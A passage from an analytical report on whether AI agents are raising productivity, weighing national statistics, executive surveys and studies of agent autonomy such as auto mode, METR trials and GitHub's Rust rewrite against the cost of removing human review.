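The newer reading of the adjusted measure is −0.4% for the year, down from growth of 0.07% in the year to the first quarter. The San Francisco Fed published the newer reading in August, before the Bureau raised its estimate of second-quarter growth. If the whole revision carried over, the figure for the year would be about −0.2%.

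Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, found no strong evidence of a lasting change in labour productivity or total factor productivity. They think the gains so far reflect better tools for workers rather than a broader advance. But they also point out that the signals were similarly mixed in the early 1990s, before the computer boom, and that the start of such a boom is "usually only obvious with the benefit of some hindsight" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

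Total factor productivity is closer to what a manager wants to know about agents than labour productivity, which ignores spending on chips and software. A company that gets 2% more from each hour of work but spends all of the gain on chips and software is no better off. An adjusted figure near zero suggests that, across the economy, extra output has roughly matched the cost of extra inputs and effort.

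Neither measure can settle whether AI works. Nobody can observe effort directly, so the utilisation adjustment is an estimate. Measured total factor productivity may also be too low at this stage if companies are making the hidden investments behind the J-curve. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, think the combination of surging AI investment and ordinary productivity growth is consistent with that pattern.

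The US national accounts also have no separate category for AI, so economists have to infer its effects. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* infers them from Bureau of Economic Analysis industry data. Its main estimate is that AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but the results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

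### Whether AI explains the pickup

Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the idea of the J-curve, has argued that the gains from AI have begun. The economist Alex Imas moved towards the same view in March, after a large upward revision to the national data. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026) describes the new figures as showing signs of gains from AI. IP Carrier's *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026) notes that the US economy grew by about 2.5% a year for three years while employment growth slowed almost to zero. This pattern fits Brynjolfsson's and Imas's view, because AI that let companies produce more without hiring would have that effect.

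Factors other than AI could also explain the pickup in American productivity growth. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes it to companies that kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later shed the surplus. That would raise output per hour even if nobody adopted a new technology. Compared with 2013–2019, output growth has barely changed, but growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year.

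CSIS tested this explanation by comparing industries. Those that had kept the most surplus staff saw the sharpest slowdown in hours worked after 2022. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted where hours would slow most or where productivity would accelerate.

The industry data on productivity end in 2024, so they are better evidence about chatbots than about agents, which spread later. Output grew unusually fast in the third quarter of 2026, which fits less well with the explanation that productivity picked up because companies shed surplus staff. If output keeps growing that fast for another year, that explanation will no longer be enough.

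Syverson compared sectors using adoption data from 2025 and found that those using more AI had somewhat larger productivity gains, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. The correlation more than doubles when retail, where productivity rose sharply with little use of AI, is excluded. Syverson warns against relying on a result that requires leaving out a sector that doesn't fit, and concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI is raising national productivity.

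Tighter immigration policy may also have raised measured productivity by slowing workforce growth, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to US productivity in total since 2019, according to Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By Furman's count, productivity had grown 2.1% a year over that period, or about 14% in total. Growth at the earlier rate of 1.5% would have produced about 10%. AI would then explain roughly an eighth of the extra growth.

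Furman remained cautious in November, estimating in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3% and calling the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical. He told Yicai that there had been no AI miracle, since total factor productivity was falling in 2026. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board also think AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup in productivity mostly predates generative AI.

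Most of these economists still expect larger gains. Furman thinks productivity growth could settle at about 2.5% a year, and Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting effects are likely. AI has probably had little effect at the national level so far, and the economists disagree much less about that than about the next few years.

Furman also divides companies into three groups. Some have become less productive for now because staff are spending time learning to use AI. Most have not yet used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. If that is right, a small average gain nationally could hide large gains at a minority of companies.

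### What executives report

Company surveys can show how gains vary from one company to another. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 US executives, mostly chief financial officers, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The survey is mainly the work of Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta.

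In the survey, executives estimated how much AI had changed various results in 2025 and how much it would change them in 2026. They chose from bands such as "increased somewhat", which meant 1% to 5%, and the researchers used the middle of each band. "Little to no change" counted as zero.

Baslandze and colleagues then compared two measures of productivity. The reported gain is the executive's answer about output per worker. The implied gain is the change in revenue that the executive attributed to AI, minus the change in employment. If a financial officer says AI raised output per worker by 1% to 5% but made little difference to revenue or staff numbers, the reported gain is 3%, the midpoint of that range, and the implied gain is zero.

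| Measure | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies investing in AI | 58.5% | 85.4% |
| Median spending on AI | $2,000 | $35,000 |
| Average reported productivity gain | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Average implied productivity gain | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Median implied productivity gain | 0% | 0% |

The average implied gain in 2025 was a third of the reported gain. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects quality improvements and a delay before better work raises revenue. In all four broad sectors, the reported gain for 2025 was close to the implied gain executives expected for 2026, which is consistent with a delay of about a year.

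But the figure for 2026 is a forecast by the same executives. If they overestimated what AI had done for their staff, they may also have overestimated the revenue that would follow. The survey panel has a good record of predicting its companies' total sales a year ahead, but total sales are easier to check than the part due to AI. Some of the gap could also be time that staff did save but used for work that brought in no extra revenue.

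The implied gain isn't strictly a measured return either. It uses revenue and employment, which companies record, but an executive still has to judge how much of each change AI caused, because companies have no record of what the figures would have been without AI.

The average gains come from a minority of companies. In 2025, answers from at least three-quarters of executives implied no gain or a loss, while answers from at least a tenth implied a gain of 3% or more. This is close to what Furman describes, although the answer bands were wide enough that a gain of half a percent could also be counted as zero.

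In May, Baslandze and colleagues published a revised version with 734 responses and almost the same main results. The March version describes the implied gain as expected to roughly double, although the expected increase is a tripling.

The revision also reports expected gains for 2026 of 1.62% at small companies and 2.41% at those with at least 500 employees. It labels these figures medians, but they are almost certainly averages, because weighting them by each group's share of companies gives 1.8%, the average for the whole sample, while the March version puts the median at zero. The difference matters because a median of 1.62% would mean that the typical small company expected a gain.

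A larger study, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026), uses survey responses from nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Baslandze and colleagues report that, where the two surveys covered the same topics at about the same time, respondents to both had seen small changes in productivity and employment and expected moderate ones in the near future.

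AI's effect on profits is similarly limited. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that this share had not grown. The figure counts effects of any size, so it is a generous measure of returns.

Companies nevertheless mention AI more and more when they discuss productivity on calls with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). They have an incentive to do so because share prices respond to claims about AI. Federal Reserve economists noted in July that financial markets had reacted strongly to news about AI, while national data on output and jobs showed few signs of a broad change (Federal Reserve, 2026).

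### Whether companies wait for returns

Most companies do not wait for measured returns before they spend more on AI. The typical company in the Duke and Federal Reserve survey had no implied gain in 2025, yet median spending was expected to rise from $2,000 to $35,000. Average spending, which a few very large companies dominate, was expected to rise 44%, from $5.8 million to $8.3 million.

Nearly a third of the companies that planned to invest in 2026 had not done so in 2025. They may have learned from free tools or other companies, but they had no returns of their own to judge by. The increase in the number of companies investing may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the survey asked whether companies had invested in 2025 but counted any planned spending above zero for 2026. A company with one cheap subscription might have said it did not invest in 2025 and still entered a small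 sum for 2026.

Of the companies that had not invested in 2025, 42% considered the technology too immature, 36% said their workforce lacked training, and 36% had concerns about privacy. Only 7% said they were unimpressed with AI. These answers support the view that adoption takes time, but they suggest that companies were waiting more for better tools and trained staff than for proof of profit.

Companies have little reason to wait for evidence of returns when AI costs so little. In the May revision, median planned spending for 2026 was $357 per employee at small companies and $258 at large ones. If an employee costs $80,000 a year, that is about the cost of one working day, so the spending pays for itself if AI saves each employee one day of useful work a year. Few companies could detect a gain that small in their accounts, and measuring it first might cost more than the AI.

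The same reasoning is dangerous when a company applies it to an agent's permissions. A shop that buys a useless chatbot subscription loses the price of the subscription, but if it lets an agent change the payment system without review, the possible loss doesn't depend on the agent's price. In the cost model, the shop learns nothing from a cheap trial about h, the expected harm from an unreviewed action. Companies used to buying AI before they can measure its benefits may also grant agents permissions without knowing how large the risks are.

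AI suppliers are making much larger commitments ahead of returns. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan examined loans from large US banks and found that, from early 2023, credit for investment grew about 6% more for companies in industries that supply the AI boom than for the same banks' other borrowers. These companies' credit grew faster even though their interest rates rose 0.4 percentage points more. They are borrowing to meet the demand they expect from customers, so their borrowing reflects expected returns.

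Governments have also begun to count on the gains. In February 2026, according to CSIS, the Congressional Budget Office added an allowance for AI to its productivity forecast for the first time. CSIS estimates that federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over ten years if the recent rise in productivity proves temporary.

This evidence weakens one part of the case for a delay. Companies have bought AI despite low measured returns, because the returns they expect have been reason enough. But they still spend small amounts on it, and Carollo and colleagues find that most companies use AI lightly or not at all.

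The surveys also bear on whether disappointment will lead companies to remove human checks. In 2025 executives believed, on average, that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8%, so few had obvious reason to be disappointed. They also expected the implied gain to triple within a year. If revenue in 2026 falls short of that forecast, more managers will have to explain the shortfall, and the pressure to remove slow steps such as human checks could grow even though AI has become no less useful. If the forecast is right, that pressure is more likely to come from AI's success.

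### What surveys about AI cannot show about agents

An executive answering a question about AI may be thinking of a chatbot that drafts advertisements or an agent that pays suppliers. Most of the spending that Baslandze and colleagues recorded went on subscriptions, services and training. Companies found AI most useful for work such as marketing, forecasting and reporting, and less useful for high-stakes decisions that depend on the details of a case, such as tax strategy. The results therefore probably reflect AI that helps people with their work more than agents that act alone.

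The survey also closed in January 2026, so its figures for that year are plans. Since then, companies may have moved much of their spending to agents, or given up on them, without changing the total.

These surveys also cannot be used to measure the return to autonomy, because they do not separate reviewed work from unreviewed work. A company that reports a 3% gain might have earned all of it from work that people checked. Companies that invested in AI mainly to develop products or reach customers had larger implied gains, but those that wanted to cut labour costs did not. This gives little support to the idea that the early gains came from replacing people, and it is at most indirect evidence of whether anyone reviewed the AI's work.

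Spending on agents is also a poor guide to what they are allowed to do. A chief financial officer sees the bill for an agent but may not know which systems it can reach or how often an engineer approves its actions. The online shop's chief financial officer could report the same spending, revenue and number of staff whether the engineers approved every repair or none.

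## How much of the gain comes from autonomy itself

To measure how much it gains from skipping review, the online shop would have to compare the same agent with and without approval. Suppose its engineers finish 10 repairs a week by hand, 20 with an agent whose every step they approve, and 25 when the agent works alone. The agent adds 15 repairs, but only five come from autonomy. If fixing the unreviewed agent's extra mistakes takes as long as two repairs, the gain from autonomy drops to three. A company that goes straight from manual work to an unsupervised agent sees only the combined gain and may credit all of it to autonomy.

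### An experiment that would separate the two gains

A good experiment would randomly assign teams to work with no agent, with an agent whose every action they approve, or with the same agent acting without approval. The agent would have the same permissions in both groups that use it. The difference between the first two groups is the gain from using an agent at all, and the difference between the last two is the return to autonomy. Most companies also review finished work, so a fuller version would add a group in which nobody reads the work before it takes effect.

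Researchers should assign whole teams to each condition for several weeks, rather than assigning single tasks. An engineer who no longer has to watch one agent can start a second, so part of the benefit of leaving the first alone shows up in other tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks its own 2025 trial may understate what AI can do for this reason, because developers worked on one issue at a time.

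The researchers would also need to count the time people later spend correcting the output and judge its value, not just its quantity. Even then, they would learn much more about time saved than about rare disasters. The nearest existing evidence falls well short of this design.

### What auto mode adds to output

Anthropic's auto mode comes close to isolating the effect of autonomy, because it removes most approvals from an agent that otherwise stays much the same. Anthropic reported in August that, among Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (code changes submitted for review). It did not report the number of users, the period, or any adjustment for differences between users.

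Waiting time alone could produce a gain of that size. Imagine an agent that works for two minutes and then waits half a minute for someone to approve its next command, so that it is idle for a fifth of the time. With auto mode, according to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If the imaginary agent worked for 18 minutes between the same half-minute waits, it would get about 22% more done. Removing every interruption would raise the gain only to 25%. In general, if an agent spends a share w of its time waiting for approval, ending the waits can multiply its output by at most

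1/(1 − w)

Under the same formula, requiring approvals loses much more output at night, when nobody is there to give them. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. An agent that needed approval every few minutes would have stopped soon after the engineer went to bed, so nearly all of that night's output was a return to autonomy.

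The 25% is an association, though. Anthropic published it a week before auto mode became the default on some plans, so it presumably reflects mostly people or companies that had chosen the setting. If the people who switched already submitted 20% more pull requests than others, auto mode would explain a rise of only about 4%. The 25% could also understate the effect, since some people outside auto mode had already turned approvals off.

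Auto mode also leaves a later human check in place. Adobe and Nuro use it to produce finished pull requests, which engineers then review. The 25% is therefore closer to the gain from moving human review from single actions to finished work, with an automated check in between. It does not measure what a company would gain by dropping the later review too.

More pull requests may not mean much more software. In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's data, supervised agents increased releases by less than a third as much as they increased pull requests. If the same ratio held for auto mode, its extra pull requests would increase releases by only about 8%.

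### The same people with more and less autonomy

Researchers can have the same people try several levels of autonomy, which avoids comparing keen users with reluctant ones. *HiLSVA* (2026) did this with an agent that produces scientific visualisations. Each participant used the agent in three modes, ranging from full autonomy to active human participation, and each of the first three tasks was done equally often in each mode.

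Average completion time rose with the person's involvement, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The reported effect size still implies that, in this sample, a fully autonomous run was faster than a closely supervised one in roughly three out of four comparisons. With so few participants, a real saving could easily fail to reach significance.

For a final task, participants could choose the mode. Seven chose full autonomy, two chose the middle setting and three chose the one that involved them most. Most therefore preferred more autonomy without reliable evidence that it saved time, and companies might do the same.

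*Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compared a copilot, which helps while the developer writes the code, with an agent that does more by itself on the same type of programming task. Participants were more productive with the agent, even though they were used to copilots and new to agents, but they had trouble understanding what it had produced. The two tools differ in what they can do as well as in how closely people supervise them, so the result combines the gain from a better tool with the return to autonomy.

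### What supervised agents gain

The first gain, from using an agent under supervision, was not always positive. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects, with or without AI. When they used AI, they mostly worked with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. According to the summary in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers estimated that it had made them 20% more productive.

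*Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that the developers used the agent interactively and accepted only 44% of the code it generated. Autonomy would probably have made the result worse, because the other 56% would also have gone into the projects. The developers also spent 9% of their time waiting for the AI, whereas auto mode is meant to keep the agent from waiting for the person.

Agents have improved a great deal since then, and METR now finds such trials expensive to run because developers lose so much by working without AI. In February 2026 it tried a cheaper method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work in each transcript without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent, and found that staff saved time by a factor of about 1.5 to 13.

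METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity. The AI model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates METR compared them with, and most were too high. People also used AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and an hour saved on such a task is worth less than an hour saved on necessary work. For one staff member, these tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight pull requests.

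The method can also miss time spent checking the agent's work. METR estimated working time by counting ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who types an instruction and then reads the result for half an hour without typing might add only ten minutes to the count. The method therefore probably exaggerates the time saved most where the agent's work is hardest to check.

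One pattern in the transcripts does suggest that autonomy adds to the savings. The staff member with the largest saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others, and a person running several agents has to leave each one alone part of the time. But the number of agents differed by a factor of at most about 2.2, while the savings differed almost ninefold, so other differences between people and their tasks probably matter more. METR also warns that the extra tasks people run in parallel may be less valuable.

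### When nobody corrects the work

An agent can be useful when people review its work, even if a company would not want to use that work unreviewed. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and applies the standards it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. When one of Epoch's researchers had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

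The models released since then have not closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A draft that satisfies two-thirds of the requirements can save a colleague hours, but the colleague still has to find the unmet requirements and fix the draft.

*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) found a similar gap in office tasks that involve many related files. Twenty experts who could use agents as assistants did significantly better than agents working alone, at every level of difficulty. The experts planned and did some of the work as well as checking it, so the gap measures the value of human involvement as a whole, not of review alone.

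Freelance projects show how one of the two returns can be positive while the other is negative. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared agents' work with paid professionals' work on projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. When the benchmark was released, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

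Suppose a professional charges $500 for such a project, an agent's attempt costs $10, and checking it costs the client $20. The client tries the agent first and hires the professional if the work isn't good enough.

| Arrangement | Average cost | Share of projects with acceptable work |
|---|---|---|
| Professional only | $500 | 100% |
| Agent at 2.5%, checked | $518 | 100% |
| Agent at 15.8%, checked | $451 | 100% |
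| Agent at 15.8%, unchecked | $10 | 15.8% |

At these invented prices, using the agent loses money at a 2.5% success rate but saves $49 per project at 15.8%. If the client then drops the $20 check, about five projects in six will be unacceptable. Agents therefore become worth using for this work long before they are reliable enough to use without a check.

Human help seems to matter most when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, experts' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. An agent that runs into trouble at midnight may not get that help until morning. The comparison between experts and novices may overstate what experts contribute, because Claude rated people's expertise partly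 by whether they corrected it.

### GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot software

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent shows how large the return to autonomy might be under good conditions. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that coding agents wrote most of the new version, more than 800,000 lines in the programming language Rust, in about 14.5 weeks. The AI cost roughly $120,000, or about 15 cents a line, not counting the pay of the people involved.

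GitHub credited "just one engineer and a team of agents" in its publicity. Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Stephen Toub led the project while teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new version ran three to six times as fast in its standard configuration. This speedup measures the benefit of the new software, not of leaving agents unsupervised.

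*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. That claim concerns the gain from using agents at all. The gain from autonomy itself depends on how much review GitHub left out, and Jovanović notes that no person read all 800,000 lines.

Having engineers review the whole program might have cost roughly $200,000, well above the bill for the AI. That estimate assumes an engineer can properly review 400 lines an hour at $100 an hour, so the work would take 2,000 hours, or about a year full-time. To finish within the 14.5 weeks, GitHub would have needed three or four engineers working only on review. Even at half the estimated cost, review would still have cost close to as much as the AI.

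GitHub's actual return is lower than this saving if the unread code contains serious mistakes that a reader would have caught, and some of those could take years to appear. GitHub also sells Copilot, so it had a reason to choose a project that would go well and to publicise it.

GitHub also supervised its agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes an incremental migration in 128 pull requests, with automated testing and human review, while the company kept releasing new versions. The pull requests would have averaged more than 6,000 lines, which is a lot to read closely, but replacing the program in pieces gave GitHub more chances to notice a mistake before building on it. In the cost model, this lowers β, the measure of how strongly errors spread.

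### Why automatic checks make autonomy pay

A rewrite suits agents because the old program defines what the new one should do, and engineers can run the same tests on both. Bun, a JavaScript toolkit with more than 22 million monthly downloads, also moved to Rust, from the language Zig. Willison (2026) explains that Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they still worked on the new version, and agents could use them to do much of the initial porting. Rust's compiler also rejects several kinds of memory error that had caused many of Bun's bugs. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI has changed the economics of rewrites, which engineers used to regard as a classic mistake.

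Fast automated tests also let an agent try again. An agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If a person needed 20 minutes to check each attempt, they would spend an average of 67 minutes per success, which could easily be longer than doing the job by hand. A test that runs in seconds makes the same unreliable agent useful. Because the test replaces human review and stops bad work, it reduces both the time the agent's actions take and the harm they do when no person reviews them.

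But retrying makes gaps in the tests more dangerous. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, and the agent retries until something passes. If the agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, about 0.6% of the work that passes will be faulty. If it succeeds on 30%, about 10% will be faulty. A company that looks only at the test results would see every job pass in both cases.

Developers may also have made agents better at work that is easy to check than at other work. Hong and colleagues note that AI benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on these benchmarks. If so, agents are most capable at the tasks where people least need to check them, and a company that uses its experience with code to predict how well agents will do graphic design will expect too much.

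Auto mode's customers follow the same pattern. Nuro's overnight agents try to improve the scores of its self-driving software, and they use those scores to check whether a change has worked. The engineer who runs them goes back to manual review when Claude comments on colleagues' code. A cloud engineer at Gusto, a business software company, uses auto mode for investigations and log audits but verifies each step by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Anthropic selected these customers for a promotional article, so they are examples of sensible use, not evidence of typical use.

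### The return to autonomy by type of task

The evidence supports rough judgements about several kinds of work, but no single figure for the return to autonomy.

| Type of work | Nearest evidence | Likely return to autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting software that has thorough tests | GitHub's rewrite | Large; reading every line might have cost more than the AI did |
| Overnight work towards a measurable target | Nuro's agents | Most of the output, because nobody is there to approve actions |
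| Everyday coding, with people still reviewing finished changes | Anthropic's auto mode figure | Perhaps moderate; 25% more pull requests, before allowing for selection |
| Interactive data visualisation | *HiLSVA* | Possibly some time saved, but not statistically significant |
| Freelance and office projects that people have to judge | Center for AI Safety, Hong, *Workspace-Bench 1.0* | Usually negative if nobody checks the finished work |
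| Changes to live systems, payments and messages to outsiders | No direct comparison | Unknown |

The last row matters most for risky autonomous deployment but has the least evidence. The large returns from rewriting software depended on tests that catch mistakes before anyone relies on the work. A company could still take those returns as a reason to let agents handle payments, where a mistake such as sending money to the wrong account has already done harm by the time someone discovers it.

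Companies first let agents work without review on the tasks where they expect the fewest problems, so the known returns are a poor guide even to similar work. If a company finds that unreviewed agents save 20% on help pages and spelling corrections, the next task it hands over will probably save less and go wrong more often.

Short studies can also overstate the gains by missing problems that appear later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up development in the short term, but their code became more complex in the long term. Complex code is harder to change safely, so slower work later may offset some of the early gain. These projects used an early agent under fairly close supervision, and nobody knows yet whether stronger agents with less supervision produce better or worse code.

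Anthropic could estimate this better from data it probably already has. On August 14, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on Team plans but initially left it optional for Enterprise customers. It could compare how output changed in the two groups after that date. If it counted everyone on each plan, not only those who kept auto mode on, this would largely avoid the problem that keen users choose the setting themselves. Team and Enterprise customers differ in other ways, so Anthropic would also need to check that their output was growing at similar rates before the change. To measure value as well as volume, it could ask some of those customers how many of the extra pull requests they released and how many they later had to undo.

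## What companies have to change before agents pay

GitHub's agents were able to rewrite a program without anyone reading it in full, because tests showed whether the new version worked. A company without such tests has to build them, and it may also have to retrain staff and reorganise its work before it earns much from agents. Some of these changes add oversight, such as tests that catch an agent's mistakes, but others remove it, such as redesigning a process so that nobody approves the steps in the middle. Delaying deployment to build checks would make it safer later, but delaying it to work out which approvals to drop would only postpone the risk.

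### Early losses in American factories

The best evidence on how companies adjust to AI comes from US manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study done with the Census Bureau, covers about 28,500 factories in 2021 and about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017. Those that had adopted AI used it for tasks such as spotting defects, scheduling production and forecasting sales. The results show how companies cope with a new kind of AI, but the data predate today's agents.

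Factories that used AI more were less productive at first, though the size of the loss depends heavily on the comparison. The table shows the estimated change in productivity for a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use.

| Comparison | Change in productivity |
|---|---|
| Different factories in 2021, adjusted for size, equipment, management and other differences | −1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |
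| Factories that used AI only because they had the expertise | About −44% |

The last estimate relies on whether managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. It applies to the roughly 3% of factories whose use of AI depended on that expertise. Few of these factories were highly digitised, so their AI probably had poor data to learn from. The smaller figures are a better guide to what most factories lost.

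Firms that were using more AI by 2017 grew faster over the next four years. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with extra growth of 0.8% in employment, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in labour productivity. But the same difference in AI use was also associated with a 2.6% fall in sales between 2012 and 2017, so the average firm seems to have recovered only part of its loss by 2021. The growth figures also exclude firms that did not survive. McElheran and colleagues could not establish when the gains overtook the losses.

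The estimates imply that firms younger than about 13 years gained from AI even in the early period, while a 25-year-old firm lost about 2% and a 50-year-old firm about 4%. Firms that put more emphasis on reaching new markets also lost less.

Factories at least 25 years old lost more productivity partly because they dropped useful management routines when they adopted AI. Fewer ordinary workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. Such changes account for a 32% productivity loss, and the older factories' total loss was 68%. McElheran and colleagues therefore attribute about half of the total to these changes, but a third is a fairer estimate because losses compound, and three successive losses of 32% come to about 68%. These figures also come from the small group of factories behind the 44% estimate.

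The abandoned routines had helped workers notice problems and report them to managers. Their loss supports the view that oversight is profitable, but it also shows that companies may drop profitable oversight while adopting AI. The routines monitored production as a whole, though, and were not designed to check the AI.

In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that factories that managed production closely were more likely to use AI. A factory's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. The researchers conclude that a lack of organisational readiness is a major barrier to adoption.

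### The same agent in different workplaces

OpenAI's study of its agent Codex shows how much use can vary between workplaces. Johnston and colleagues compared use in June 2026 among people with individual accounts, people with accounts through an outside organisation, and OpenAI's own staff. They measured use partly in output tokens, the small units of text that an AI model writes.

| Measure | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI staff |
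|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ChatGPT and Codex users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once during a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a saved set of instructions or tools (a "skill") | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

At OpenAI, 28.6% of users ran at least five agents at once at some point in the week. The median employee's agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June. For the heaviest 1% of users, agents worked a total of at least about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock.

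Johnston and colleagues argue that if Codex use depended only on the model's ability, it would be about equal wherever the same model was available. They think use varies because of differences in access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for reviewing the work.

The gap is just as striking within occupations, so it exists not only because OpenAI employs more programmers than most companies do. Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's output tokens at outside organisations and 99% at OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). For people in legal roles, the figures were 1.9% and more than 85%.

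The timing also suggests that organisation matters. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January. By early April it produced about 20% of their output tokens, and within another month about 75%. During this period OpenAI ran training sessions and regularly collected feedback. However, Codex was also improving, and OpenAI doesn't limit how much its employees can use it. Those employees are also unusually familiar with AI, so another company could copy the training and see a smaller increase in use.

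People using Codex outside organisational accounts also began to delegate larger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled individual users made at least one request estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The share requesting at least an hour's work rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. Better models and more practice probably explain much of this, since these users had no company reorganising work around them. An AI model made the time estimates, and the figures count requests whether or not Codex succeeded.

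Tokens also don't measure useful output. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot nine questions, each with a 500-token answer, and gives an agent one job that takes 20,000 tokens. The agent produces 82% of the tokens but handles only a tenth of the requests. An agent that fails and starts again also writes more than one that succeeds the first time. OpenAI's figures therefore show that its staff have reorganised their work around agents, but not how much the company gained.

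### What early adopters redesigned

Lazzaro describes changes at companies outside the AI laboratories. The technology services company Kyndryl spent its first year counting its agents, then decided that the count was of little use and began to look at whole business processes. Salesforce cut its agents from hundreds to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits.

The mining company Freeport-McMoRan looked for high-volume, mostly manual work with suitable data to give to agents. It is introducing them in about ten areas, and the best results so far have been in sales invoices, which are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. Over six months, agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line. The company reports significant savings and plans to extend the system to other product lines.

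Freeport-McMoRan also set performance measures for each process that uses agents. These help managers notice when an agent is doing badly, but may not stop a wrong invoice from going out. Errors worth 1% of $500 million in invoices would come to $5 million. In this account, Lazzaro does not explain who checks the invoices before customers receive them.

These companies were among the highest-ranked for agents in a Fortune survey, so their experience is probably better than average. Adobe and Salesforce also sell agents. Other companies seem to have changed less. Genpact, which sells help with this kind of redesign, surveyed 2,005 executives. 79% said their organisations had agents in production, but only 9% said they had completed a significant change to how the organisation operates (Mills, 2026, *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*). Some of the 79% may have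 been counting chatbots.

Genpact found that 51% of the companies it classed as leaders were pursuing company-wide redesign, compared with 17% of the rest. This is weak evidence that redesign pays, because Genpact chose the leaders partly or wholly by the value they got from AI. In the same survey, 46% of executives reported difficulty putting the time saved to good use. Companies could use some of that time for better review, but Mills does not report how many did.

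Redesign can also reduce the number of people who see a piece of work. Genpact's technology chief gives the example of paying a supplier, where one department places the order, another confirms that the goods have arrived and a third checks the documents before paying. An agent that handles the whole process removes delays between departments, but it may also remove the chance for a warehouse worker to notice that half the goods are missing.

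### Checks added and approvals removed

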